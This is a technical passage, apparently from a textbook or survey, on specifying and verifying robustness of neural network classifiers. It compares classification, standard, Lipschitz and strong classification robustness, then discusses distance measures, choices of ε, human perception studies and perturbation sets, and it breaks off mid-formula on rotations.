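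The two formulations also differ in what a proof would establish. The translation of the worst-loss version allows every real vector, so a counterexample may contain a pixel value of −0.05, which no image has. The smallest-change version targets one wrong label, so a proof that no small change turns a 7 into a 1 does not rule out small changes that turn it into one of the other eight wrong digits. The untargeted condition $\mathrm{class}(f(x)) \ne \mathrm{class}(f(x^*))$ covers all the wrong digits.

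A bound on the loss also does not necessarily keep the label stable. A common loss is the cross-entropy, $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the true class $y$. With two classes, the label flips when the loss passes $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. With ten classes, no single threshold separates right from wrong answers. The network can be right when $p_y = 0.2$ (a loss of 1.61), if every other class gets a lower probability, and wrong when $p_y = 0.45$ (a loss of only 0.80), if another class gets 0.5.

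Because the third constraint describes a failure, it is easy to insert the desired behaviour there by mistake. In discussing verification, Dreossi and colleagues themselves write the target behaviour as $f(x) = f(x^*)$ for all $x$ near $x^*$. If this were used literally as the third constraint, their definition would count a network as failing exactly where it is robust.

### Four conditions on the output

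In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021), Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues keep the precondition $\|x - x^*\| \le \varepsilon$ and compare four postconditions.

| Name | Required of every $x$ in the ε-ball around $x^*$ |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness | $\mathrm{class}(f(x)) = y$ |
| Standard robustness | $\lVert f(x) - f(x^*)\rVert \le \delta$ |
| Lipschitz robustness | $\lVert f(x) - f(x^*)\rVert \le L\,\lVert x - x^*\rVert$ |
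| Strong classification robustness | $p_y(x) > \eta$ |

Here $y$ is the label of $x^*$ in the data set, and $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to that label. Networks usually compute probabilities from scores with the softmax function,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}.$$

Classification robustness has no parameter besides ε, and Casadio and colleagues consider it the easiest of the four to interpret. Most work on neural network verification uses it, according to *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025).

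Standard and Lipschitz robustness limit how much the output can change, so they also apply to networks that have no classes. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, study a controller for centimetre-sized drones modelled on the gliding seeds of the Javan cucumber. The controller outputs only the position to which the drone should shift its centre of mass. This output has no class label, so the property to check is whether a small error in the measured position leads to only a small error in the command.

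The constant $L$ is the hardest parameter to choose. An engineer may have an opinion on how far pixels, and perhaps probabilities, may change, but Casadio and colleagues doubt that anyone can say what it means for the probabilities to change by at most twice as much as the pixels.

Strong classification robustness exists mainly for training, because training needs gradients and arg max has no useful ones. The usual threshold, η = 0.52, comes from DL2, a system for training networks with logical constraints. The condition is equivalent to the worst-loss formulation, because $p_y$ stays above η throughout the ball exactly when the cross-entropy loss stays below $-\ln \eta$, which is 0.65 for η = 0.52. Casadio and colleagues nevertheless associate training against the worst loss with standard robustness.

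### A network with two inputs

A very small network is enough to separate the four conditions. Let it have two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, and two classes with the scores

$$f_A = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \qquad f_B = \max(0, x_2 - x_1).$$

At most one score is positive, and the lead of A over B is simply $f_A - f_B = x_1 - x_2$. At $x^* = (0.8, 0.4)$ the scores are 0.4 and 0, so the answer is A, which softmax turns into a probability of 0.60. Let the data set agree that A is correct, and let the largest-change distance apply to inputs and outputs alike (other distance measures would change the numbers). The most harmful change then lowers $x_1$ by ε and raises $x_2$ by ε, and the lowest lead of A in the ball is

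$$0.4 - 2\varepsilon.$$

For ε = 0.1, the lead never falls below 0.2, so classification robustness holds. At the worst point, (0.7, 0.5), the score of A drops from 0.4 to 0.2. The output moves by 0.2, so standard robustness with δ = 0.1 fails. Lipschitz robustness requires an $L$ of at least 2, because the output moves twice as far as the input. $L = 2$ is also enough, because neither score can change by more than the sum of the changes in $x_1$ and $x_2$.

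For ε = 0.18 the lowest lead is 0.04. The answer is still A throughout the ball, but at (0.62, 0.58) its probability is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.04}} \approx 0.51,$$

below the threshold of 0.52. Strong classification robustness therefore fails while ordinary classification robustness holds. A probability above 0.52 requires a lead of more than $\ln(0.52/0.48) \approx 0.08$, so the strong condition holds only for ε just under 0.16 or less.

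The input (0.5, 0.45) has scores of 0.05 for A and 0 for B. With ε = 0.1, the output moves most at (0.6, 0.35), where the score of A rises to 0.25. Standard robustness with δ = 0.2 holds, and so does Lipschitz robustness with $L = 2$. But at (0.4, 0.55) the scores are 0 and 0.15, so the network wrongly answers B, even though the output moves less than it does at (0.6, 0.35).

At (0.8, 0.4) with ε = 0.2, the ball just reaches the point (0.6, 0.6), where both scores are zero. Whether the property holds depends on whether "the highest score" allows ties. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial chapter for the specification language Vehicle, requires the score of the right label to be greater than every other score, so the tie is a counterexample. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) translates the condition into the requirement that no other label has a higher score,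 so the property holds.

Earlier sections could ignore ties by assumption, but a verifier works on exact boundaries and may return a tied point such as (0.6, 0.6). The deployed program also has to return a class there. Typical software returns whichever tied class comes first in its list, so the true answer depends on whether A or B is listed first. If ties go to A, there is no smallest change that produces B. Changes of 0.21, 0.201 and 0.2001 can all produce it, but a change of 0.2 cannot.

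### Which condition implies which

If Lipschitz robustness holds with the constant $L$, then standard robustness holds with $\delta = L\varepsilon$, because no input in the ball is further than ε from $x^*$. The reverse does not follow. Consider the one-input network

$$g(x) = \max(0, 100x) - \max(0, 100x - 0.2),$$

which is 0 for negative $x$, climbs to 0.2 at $x = 0.002$ and stays there. Around $x^* = 0$ it satisfies standard robustness with δ = 0.2 for every ε. It violates Lipschitz robustness with $L = 2$, since at $x = 0.002$ the output has moved a hundred times as far as the input.

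Casadio and colleagues also claim that some models with standard robustness are not Lipschitz-robust for any $L$. They argue that one can always bring $x$ close enough to $x^*$ to violate the inequality. This is wrong for the networks they study. ReLU networks are Lipschitz continuous, so some finite $L$ always exists. For $g$, $L = 100$ works at every distance, because $g(x)$ shrinks in proportion to $x$ as $x$ approaches 0. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) names attention, the mechanism behind current language models, as the one exception among standard layers. The slope of an attention layer grows without limit as its inputs grow, but it stays finite inside a bounded ball.

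The claim is true of some functions that ReLU networks cannot compute exactly, such as $\sqrt{|x|}$. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 0.0001$, its output changes a hundred times as much as its input, and between $x = 0$ and $x = 0.00000001$, ten thousand times as much. For ReLU networks, a weaker statement is true. For every $L$, some network satisfies standard robustness but violates Lipschitz robustness with that $L$. A specification of Lipschitz robustness is informative only if it gives a value for $L$, because every ReLU network, including those with adversarial examples, is Lipschitz-robust for some $L$.

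Lipschitz robustness is in turn weaker than a limit on the slope throughout the ball, because it compares each $x$ only with $x^*$. Wurm gives the example of a function equal to $x$ for rational numbers and 0 for all others. It satisfies the condition around 0 with $L = 1$, although it jumps in every neighbourhood of 0. ReLU networks are continuous, but they can still be steep. Suppose a network outputs 0 until $x = 0.1$, then rises to 0.1 at $x = 0.101$ and stays there. Its output never exceeds $|x|$, so it also satisfies the condition around 0 with $L = 1$, even though its slope is 100 between those two points.

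Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if η is above 0.5, because only one class can have a probability above 0.5. With η = 0.4, the true class can have probability 0.42 while another class has 0.45, so the network predicts the wrong class. The two-input network with ε = 0.18 shows that classification robustness does not imply strong classification robustness.

Casadio and colleagues find that neither of the two conditions on movement implies either of the two on the class, or the reverse. In their hypothetical example, a network gives a blurred 7 a 51% probability of being a 7. If a small change to the image raises that probability to 91%, standard robustness fails and classification robustness holds. If a small change lowers it to 49% and the answer becomes 9, standard robustness holds and classification robustness fails. Casadio and colleagues think classification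 robustness gets both cases wrong, but whether it does depends on how the output is used. A mail-sorting machine that uses only the label treats 51% and 91% alike, but sends the letter to another town if the label changes to 9. For a system that sends doubtful digits to a person for checking, the jump to 91% is the dangerous change, because the digit may then go unchecked.

The two groups do connect once the margin is known. Under standard robustness the winning score can fall by at most δ and a rival can rise by at most δ, so the class stays the same if the margin at $x^*$ is more than 2δ. At (0.5, 0.45) the margin was 0.05, far less than the 0.4 that δ = 0.2 would require. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, state the corresponding result for Lipschitz constants: with the largest-change distance, the class is the same for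 all changes smaller than

$$\frac{\text{margin}}{2L}.$$

For (0.8, 0.4) this gives 0.4/4 = 0.1, half the distance at which the class changes, because the factor 2 allows for A's score falling while B's rises, and here only A's moves. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applies the familiar rule of dividing the margin by the margin's own Lipschitz constant. For the lead $x_1 - x_2$ that constant is 2, which gives the exact distance, 0.2. The paper's theorem includes changes of exactly that size, such as the change to (0.6, 0.6), where the scores tie, so it is true there only if ties count in favour of A.

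Conversely, strong classification robustness with η = 0.52 implies standard robustness with δ = 0.48, measured on the probabilities. If the probability of the true class stays above 0.52, the other classes share less than 0.48, so no probability can change by 0.48 or more. This guarantee is weak, because few people would call a network stable if its confidence could change by almost 48 percentage points.

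Three of the four conditions depend on the scale of the scores. Multiplying both scores of the two-input network by 10 leaves every label unchanged, so classification robustness is unaffected. With ε = 0.1, however, standard robustness now needs δ = 2 instead of 0.2, and Lipschitz robustness needs $L = 20$. With ε = 0.18, the lowest probability of A rises from 0.51 to 0.60, so strong classification robustness now holds. Dividing the original scores by 10 has the opposite effects, and the network then satisfies standard robustness with δ = 0.1 although no label has changed. A value of δ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large the scores are. The ratio of margin to $L$ is unaffected by scaling because both change by the same factor.

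In the worst case, standard and Lipschitz robustness are no easier to verify than a stable class. Wurm proves that all three problems are co-NP-complete for ReLU networks under the largest-change distance. One step of the proof turns standard robustness into a question about classes by building a larger network whose outputs are all the differences $f_i(x) - f_i(x^*)$, the same differences with the opposite sign, and the constant δ. Standard robustness holds exactly when no other output ever exceeds the constant output. For the two-input network with ε = δ = 0.1, the output $f_A(x^*) - f_A(x)$ reaches 0.2 at (0.7, 0.5) and exceeds the constant 0.1, which is the violation found above.

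### The true label or the current answer

Casadio and colleagues define classification robustness with the label from the data set, whereas Xie and colleagues use the network's own output at $x^*$. The two definitions agree wherever the network is right. Suppose the data set labels (0.8, 0.4) as B, but the network outputs A everywhere in the ball with ε = 0.1. The network is then robust under the second definition but not under the first, because $x^*$ itself is a counterexample at distance zero. Someone who reads only "not robust" may look for an attack when the network has misclassified $x^*$ itself.

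Vehicle's tutorial takes the label from the data set, so a network that classifies 88% of the test pictures correctly can be robust on at most 88% of them. The percentage of robust pictures depends on both accuracy and stability, and a low value does not show which one is lacking.

People want the combination anyway, because stability alone is worth little. A constant classifier, such as the one that always answers "ostrich", even satisfies standard robustness for δ = 0 and Lipschitz robustness for $L = 0$. Brau and colleagues therefore measure robust accuracy, the probability that the answer is both correct and stable for a random picture $X$ with label $Y$:

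$$\mathrm{Acc}(f, \varepsilon) = \mathbb{P}\big(\mathrm{class}(f(X)) = Y \;\text{ and }\; f \text{ is ε-robust at } X\big).$$

If ten classes are equally common, the constant classifier scores 10% for every ε.

Once the network is in use, its inputs come without labels, so robustness can only be checked against the network's current answer. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require knowing the true class at that moment. Casadio and colleagues prefer the current answer in training too, since a penalty meant for instability would otherwise also apply to stable mistakes. Strong classification robustness cannot use the current answer, because finding the current class requires the arg max that the condition was designed to avoid.

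Wurm considers a third version, which requires some class to win throughout the ball without specifying which one. It seems equivalent to the version with the current answer, since $x^*$ lies in the ball and any such class must win there, but it doesn't require computing the answer at $x^*$ first. With activation functions that contain exponentials, it may be impossible to compute exactly which of two scores is higher, so the two versions need not be equally hard to check. For ReLU networks, Wurm shows that each can be converted efficiently into the other.

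Fixed labels can also contradict each other. Suppose the data set labels (0.5, 0.45) as A and (0.45, 0.5) as B. With ε = 0.1, both balls contain (0.475, 0.475), which would have to belong to both classes, so no network can satisfy the property at both inputs. Replacing the label with the network's current answer does not help, because any network that classifies both inputs correctly changes its answer within a distance of 0.05. Standard robustness avoids this conflict because the scores can change gradually from one class to the other. Casadio and colleagues therefore advise against both classification conditions where possible, though they concede that the labelled inputs in most data sets lie far enough from the boundaries between classes.

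### Verified percentages on small networks

Casadio and colleagues also measured how often trained networks satisfy these conditions. They used Fashion-MNIST, which has 28 × 28 greyscale pictures of clothes in ten classes, and cropped 48 × 48 greyscale pictures of German traffic signs, also in ten classes. Each network had a hidden layer of only 30 ReLUs, to keep verification feasible, and ten outputs clamped between −100 and 100.

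For each data set they trained four networks. The baseline used the cross-entropy loss alone, and the other three added a penalty for violating strong classification, standard or Lipschitz robustness. The parameters were ε = 0.1, δ = 10, $L = 10$ and η = 0.52, with the largest-change distance throughout. The verifier Marabou then checked three of the conditions around 200 test pictures per data set. The entries are the percentages of pictures for which the condition held:

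| Data set and condition checked | Baseline | Trained for strong classification | Trained for standard | Trained for Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes, classification | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 34.0 |
| Clothes, standard | 0.5 | 1.0 | 65.8 | 100.0 |
| Clothes, Lipschitz | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Traffic signs, classification | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Traffic signs, standard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 97.0 |
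| Traffic signs, Lipschitz | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

(A share of 65.8% would be 131.6 out of 200 pictures, so that entry must rest on a different number.)

Random testing gave much higher figures than those in the table. When Casadio and colleagues drew random points from the balls, standard robustness held at 100% of the points and strong classification robustness at more than 98%. These percentages are for sampled points, while the table's figures are for whole balls, and a single bad point is enough to fail a ball.

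Training for Lipschitz robustness raised standard robustness on clothes from 0.5% to 100%, the most striking result. Casadio and colleagues conclude that training for a stronger condition helps in verifying a weaker one, but their choice of parameters may explain the rise more simply. With ε = 0.1, Lipschitz robustness with $L = 10$ lets the output move by at most 1 at the edge of the ball, whereas the standard condition allows 10. The Lipschitz network was therefore trained against a limit at least ten times as tight as the one in the standard condition. A fair comparison of the two forms would need $L = 100$ or δ = 1.

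Smaller scores may also account for part of the gain. Classification robustness, which does not depend on the scale of the scores, improved much less. The share of pictures with a verifiably stable label rose from 1.5% to 34% on clothes, but only from 0.5% to 4.5% on traffic signs, even though the last network satisfied standard robustness for around 97% of the signs. With δ = 10, standard robustness guarantees a stable label only if the margin exceeds 20.

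Training for strong classification robustness achieved almost nothing, but this is only weak evidence against the condition. The argument that strong classification robustness implies classification robustness assumes that the network outputs probabilities. These networks output clamped scores instead, because Marabou could not handle a softmax. The scores could go up to 100, so another class could still score higher than one that scored above 0.52.

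The strictness of the condition at $L = 10$ helps explain the zeros for Lipschitz robustness. Close to $x^*$, the absolute values of each score's slopes with respect to the 784 pixels must add up to at most 10. That allows an average of about 0.013 per pixel, for scores that can range over 200 units. Each of these networks satisfies the condition for some larger $L$. Casadio and colleagues describe the property as not yet feasible for solvers such as Marabou, but the table does not separate pictures with a counterexample from pictures on which the solver stopped without an answer.

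These results are from 2021 and cover networks with 30 hidden units. Researchers have since made much progress by building the Lipschitz constant into the network instead. Brau and colleagues describe layers whose weights cannot increase the distance between two inputs. ReLUs cannot increase it either, so the whole network has $L = 1$ at every input, and no verifier has to prove it. Running the network once gives the margin, which determines a radius within which the class does not change. If training does not produce large margins, the radii will still be correct but close to zero.

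Under the largest-change distance this design has a cost. Zhang and colleagues consider $d$ inputs that are each 0 or 1 and simple questions about them, such as whether all of them are 1. A function with $L = 1$ can answer with a guaranteed radius of ½. But if every layer consists of an affine step with this limit and an activation function applied to each unit separately, there are data sets for such questions on which no network can guarantee more than

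$$\frac{1}{2d}.$$

For 784 black-or-white pixels, that is about 0.0006. The absolute weights of each unit can sum to at most 1, so when a unit depends on $d$ inputs, a typical input gets a weight of about $1/d$ and barely affects the score. Zhang and colleagues avoid this limit with units that sort their inputs before weighting them. Such a unit can put all its weight on the smallest or largest input, and sorting still has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

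## Choosing the distance measure and the size of the perturbation

Whoever writes a property has to choose the distance measure and the number ε in the precondition $\|x - x^*\| \le \varepsilon$, since both are free parameters in the scheme of Dreossi and colleagues. With a bad choice, a valid proof can establish almost nothing, or even that the network gives wrong answers.

### Four measures of distance

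Researchers mostly use four distances. If $d_i = x_i - x^*_i$ is the change in pixel $i$, they are

$$L_0 = \#\{i : d_i \neq 0\}, \quad L_1 = \sum_i |d_i|, \quad L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}, \quad L_\infty = \max_i |d_i|.$$

L0 counts the changed pixels, however much each one changes. L1 adds up the changes, L2 is the Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest-change distance. The four disagree about which changes to a 28 × 28 picture are small:

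| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 784 pixels become brighter by 0.1 | 784 | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| One pixel turns from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A white stroke, 2 pixels wide and 20 high, moves sideways by one pixel | 40 | 40 | 6.3 | 1 |

The first row assumes that no pixel was already brighter than 0.9. The faint brightening is a tenth the size of the single white pixel by L∞, but 78 times its size by L1. An L∞ ball with ε = 0.1 contains the brightened picture but not the one with the white pixel. An L2 ball with ε = 2.8 contains both, along with every picture in which seven pixels turn from black to white.

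None of the four distances handles the moved stroke well. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that people hardly notice when an image shifts by one pixel, although for most images this is a large change in any of these distances. An L∞ ball needs ε = 1 to include the moved stroke, and a ball that large contains every possible image. Properties about shifts and rotations therefore need a different kind of perturbation set.

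Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, looked for the closest pairs of MNIST digits with different labels, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. The closest pair by L1 is a 7 and a 9 that differ in 91 pixels. Their distance is 19.9 in L1, 3.21 in L2 and 0.996 in L∞. Brightening a mostly black digit by 0.15 changes it by about 4 in L2, so an L2 ball around the 7 that includes the brightened 7 also includes the 9. An L∞ ball with ε = 0.15 includes the brightened 7 and stays far from the 9. Goodfellow concludes that some distances are better than others for extending a picture's label to its neighbours.

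Most verification research uses L∞. Meng and colleagues connect this with the fast gradient sign method, an attack that moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who introduced the attack in 2014, argued that digital devices do not register a sufficiently small change in a pixel. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls L∞ "a reasonable but arbitrary choice", since people also react to the number of changed pixels. The argument about digital devices also does not justify ε = 0.1, because with 256 levels of brightness, rounding is certain to remove a change only if it is below half a step, or about 0.002.

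L∞ is also convenient because its balls are boxes. An L0 ball is much harder to handle. If 20 of the 784 pixels may change, there are about $2 \times 10^{39}$ ways to choose them, and each choice gives a different 20-dimensional box. Researchers still work on the other distances. For example, *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) studies attacks with a bound on L1.

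### Distances and human perception

Many papers justify a small ε by saying people cannot see the change. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers on adversarial examples and found that 27 used p-norm distances. About half of the 27 used them because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that the distances match human perception, and the rest gave no reason.

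Sen and colleagues then tested the assumption with an experiment that covers the whole family at once. For any $p > 0$, the $L_p$ distance is

$$L_p = \Big(\sum_i |d_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

If $s$ colour values all change by the same amount $a$, the $L_p$ distance between the original picture and the changed one is $a\,s^{1/p}$. If people noticed a change once its $L_p$ distance passed some threshold, then two changes to the same picture that affect equally many values would become noticeable at the same $a$, whatever the value of $p$. In one experiment, participants increased the change to a picture step by step and stopped when they saw a difference from the original. On a photograph of a cat, the researchers changed 288 red values, which were either scattered at random or placed around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered changes at $a = 62$ (on a scale from 0 to 255) and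 the changes around the eyes at $a = 37$. No choice of $p$ explains this difference, because $L_p$ distances do not depend on where the changed pixels are.

The results come from three photographs and from the 42 of 68 participants who were attentive. The study tested whether people notice a change, which is a stricter test than robustness needs, since a robustness property only requires the label to stay correct. A person can notice that a photograph has become grainy and still see a cat in it.

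Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked about labels. Their 399 participants chose one of ten labels for each picture. Some saw original pictures, some saw adversarial examples made to fool a network, and some saw pictures altered to mislead people as well, by changes of about the same size. The figures are the average percentages of correct labels:

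| Pictures and size of the change | Original | Made to fool a network | Made to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, L0, about 5% of the pixels | 95 | 97 | 3 |
| Small colour photographs, L2 = 6 | 93 | 89 | 57 |
| Small colour photographs, L∞ = 0.1 | 91 | 79 | 36 |

The L0 result is the clearest. A member of the team redrew the digits by hand, changing about 35 pixels on average, and people confidently read a different digit. With the photographs, participants' confidence fell from about 4.4 to about 3 on a five-point scale, so many were probably guessing. The robustness formula requires the original label even for a picture that people cannot identify, although it is unclear what a network should answer in that case.

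Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that perturbations within smaller bounds might not mislead people. Their L∞ bound of 0.1 is about three times the 8/255 (about 0.031) that researchers commonly used for such photographs.

### An ε that is too small

If ε is below 1/255, the L∞ ball around an 8-bit picture contains no other 8-bit picture. Every network therefore satisfies the property if only 8-bit pictures count, although a verifier may still report a counterexample whose pixel values fall between the 8-bit levels. Even the ε of 0.005 that researchers have used for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, lets each pixel value in an 8-bit picture change by only one step of 1/255.

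A property can also be too weak because its ball excludes the known failures. Szegedy and colleagues' attack on MNIST changed the pixels by 0.058 on average, and the largest change in a picture is at least as big as the average one. A proof of robustness for ε = 0.01 could therefore hold around many digits even for the network they defeated.

### Balls that overlap

If two inputs have different labels and their ε-balls overlap, no classifier can satisfy the property around both. The balls overlap whenever the inputs are at most 2ε apart, so anyone using labels from a data set can check for such conflicts before running a verifier.

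Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, made this check for four data sets. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, SVHN contains photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses some of the ImageNet classes. For each picture they found the nearest training picture with a different label, measured in L∞. The last column halves the smallest distance within the training set:

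| Data set | Typical ε in 2020 | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | ε at which training balls first touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The typical values of ε are all small enough to avoid overlaps, though only narrowly for SVHN. The figures for SVHN leave out three of its 73,257 training pictures, including a duplicate with conflicting labels. If a picture appears twice with different labels, no network can satisfy the property, even with ε = 0. Restricted ImageNet also contains three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy pictures.

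On MNIST, no network can satisfy the property around every training digit at ε = 0.4, because at least one pair of differently labelled digits is only 0.737 apart, which is less than 2ε. A network can still satisfy it around most of the digits, but a reported percentage does not show which failures were unavoidable.

Yang and colleagues call classes $r$-separated if inputs from different classes are always at least $2r$ apart. They prove that a classifier can then be accurate and robust at once, and the proof builds one. Let $X_i$ be the set of all inputs of class $i$, give each class the score

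$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}(x, X_i),$$

and choose the class with the lowest score. For an input of class $y$, the score of $y$ is 0 and every other score is at least 2. Moving the input by less than $r$ changes each score by less than 1, because the distance to a set cannot change by more than the length of the move. The score of $y$ therefore stays below 1 and all the others stay above 1. (The theorem also includes moves of exactly $r$, but if two classes are exactly $2r$ apart, the point halfway has two scores of 1 and belongs to both balls.)

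This answers the suggestion that accuracy and robustness must conflict on such data. Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for the conflict seen in practice. But the classifier in the proof needs the complete sets $X_i$, which contain every picture of a class that anyone might take. For pedestrians, having this set would amount to having the missing predicate $\mathrm{Ped}$. Comparing a new picture with the available examples instead does not always work because, as *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out, a picture can be far from all the other classes and even farther from the examples of its own.

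Outside these image collections, separation is less reliable. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) measured separation in 13 data sets used for decision trees, which are models that classify inputs through a series of simple tests. Eight were fully separated. Separating the classes in the other five required removing between 3% and 32% of the points.

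### Labels that change inside a ball

Even if no two balls overlap, a ball may contain pictures that are not in the data set and that people would label differently from its centre. The smallest distance in the data set is a weak safeguard against this under L∞, because a single pixel that differs by 0.737 is enough to put two pictures at least 0.737 apart.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues searched for invariance-based adversarial examples. These are the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples, because the change alters what people see but not the network's answer. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

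The researchers started from 100 random MNIST test digits. For each one, a program searched for a similar training picture of another digit, allowing for small shifts, rotations and changes of size. It then moved the original towards that picture as far as the bound ε allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the bound. Forty people each labelled 100 pictures, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit.

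| Bound | Successful, made by the program | Successful, made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

With ε = 0.3, the MNIST balls in Yang's measurements do not overlap, yet about a fifth of the program's pictures got a new label. Avoiding overlaps is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a sensible ε.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a 2019 network proven to give the right answer throughout the ball of radius ε = 0.4 around each of at least 87% of the test digits. The network kept the original label on 96% of the 100 pictures the program made for that bound. Its labels matched the human labellers' on 63% of those pictures (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on 12% of the pictures made by hand. The proof is correct, but the property required the network to keep the old label for pictures that had become different digits.

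For digits in pure black and white, a network can satisfy such a property by first rounding each pixel to 0 or 1. Rounding undoes every change smaller than 0.5, so the network is robust for ε = 0.4 around all of these digits. People, however, also see the grey strokes that the rounding erases. Tramèr and colleagues mention a similar clue in the real MNIST data. The number of pixels brighter than 0.5 helps to recognise an 8 and hardly changes when pixels change by 0.4, but it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. At ε = 0.5 the property becomes absurd for any network, because every ball then contains the uniformly grey picture.

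For each input $x$, let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that would make people label it differently. If ε is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the property requires the network to mislabel some input in the ball. If ε is smaller, the property doesn't cover pictures farther away that people would still label like $x$, such as the one with the moved stroke. A better distance measure would reduce this conflict, but removing it would require every input of the same class to be closer to $x$ than any input of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as classifying perfectly. With that distance, one could keep a single example of each class and give every new input the label of the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier would let one define the distance as 0 within a class and 1 between classes. The search for an ideal ball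 is therefore circular in the same way as the attempt to define $\mathrm{Ped}$.

There is less evidence for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, at an L2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same L2 size was imperceptible. They also cite work in which a change of 16/255 in L∞ made a cat look like a shower curtain, and work in which changes of 32/255 gradually turned CIFAR-10 pictures into other classes. These bounds are two and four times the common 8/255. These results don't show that people relabel pictures within 8/255, but nobody has proved that they never do.

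### Attackers and the case for a minimal requirement

Gilmer and colleagues object that the ε-ball does not describe what attackers do. They looked for a real system where an attacker would need to make the changed input indistinguishable from the original to people, and found no compelling case. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture, because viewers don't mind. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. An attacker may not need to change anything, since any classifier that makes mistakes on ordinary pictures will eventually get one wrong if the attacker keeps trying new ones. Gilmer and colleagues note that many defences against small changes increase the number of these ordinary mistakes, which makes it easier for an attacker to find one.

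They also attacked the best MNIST defence of the time, whose designers had trained it to withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.3. They reduced its accuracy to 0% by changing only the background, at least a few pixels away from the digit, which stayed legible. When they instead drew a line across the picture at a random angle, they needed a median of six attempts to cause an error. Such pictures lie far outside the ball, so they would not contradict a proof of robustness within it, but they show that such a proof does not make the system secure.

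ε-balls can be defended as serving a more modest purpose. According to Gilmer, Goodfellow and colleagues, the ε-balls in the 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy were intended as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. Within a small enough ball, every picture can be given the label of the centre, so researchers can test the network on pictures that nobody has labelled. Gilmer and colleagues accept that sufficiently small changes are indistinguishable. If ε is that small and the network classifies the centre correctly, every counterexample is a real mistake, whether or not an attacker would ever use it. The hope was that solutions to the toy problem would carry over to other kinds of change, but Gilmer and colleagues think this has not happened.

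This defence works for small balls and for claims about the absence of certain mistakes. It is weaker as a defence of training for robustness. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks for robustness with various values of ε, and even those trained with values below 0.1 matched people's labels for the altered digits less often than an ordinary network did. Someone who trains for a minimal requirement should therefore also check which changes to the input the network no longer responds to.

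### Different bounds for different inputs

The formula allows a different ε around each input. Sharif and colleagues suggest setting a separate bound for each picture, but they note that this requires either a sound automatic method or a person to judge every picture. Half the distance to the nearest example with a different label is easy to compute, and balls with a smaller radius than this never overlap when their centres have different labels. But on MNIST this would allow ε to exceed 0.3 for every training digit, so it can only serve as an upper limit.

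The bound can also differ between the numbers that make up one input. The precondition then becomes

$$|x_i - x^*_i| \le \varepsilon_i \quad \text{for every } i,$$

which still takes only two linear inequalities per number. For pixels there is seldom a reason to prefer one over another in advance. For the five inputs of ACAS Xu, a single ε makes little sense: in feet and radians, ε = 0.1 would allow an error of about an inch in the distance to the other aircraft and of almost six degrees in its direction. There an engineer can set each $\varepsilon_i$ from the known error of the sensor that measures it.

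## Describing input changes by their meaning

Moving a stroke by one pixel changes some pixel values too much to fit within any useful L∞ ball, so a property about such changes needs a different perturbation set (the set of changed inputs over which the answer must stay the same). Researchers build these sets using formulas that transform a picture, programs that draw a scene, or trained models. A proof assumes that the formula, program or model is correct, so if it contains an error, even a valid proof may not establish robustness to the intended changes.

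### Rotations and shifts

For rotations by up to 10 degrees, local robustness becomes

$$\forall \theta \in [-10^\circ, 10^\circ].\;\; \mathrm{class}(f(T_\theta(x^*))) = \mathrm{class}(f(x^*)),$$

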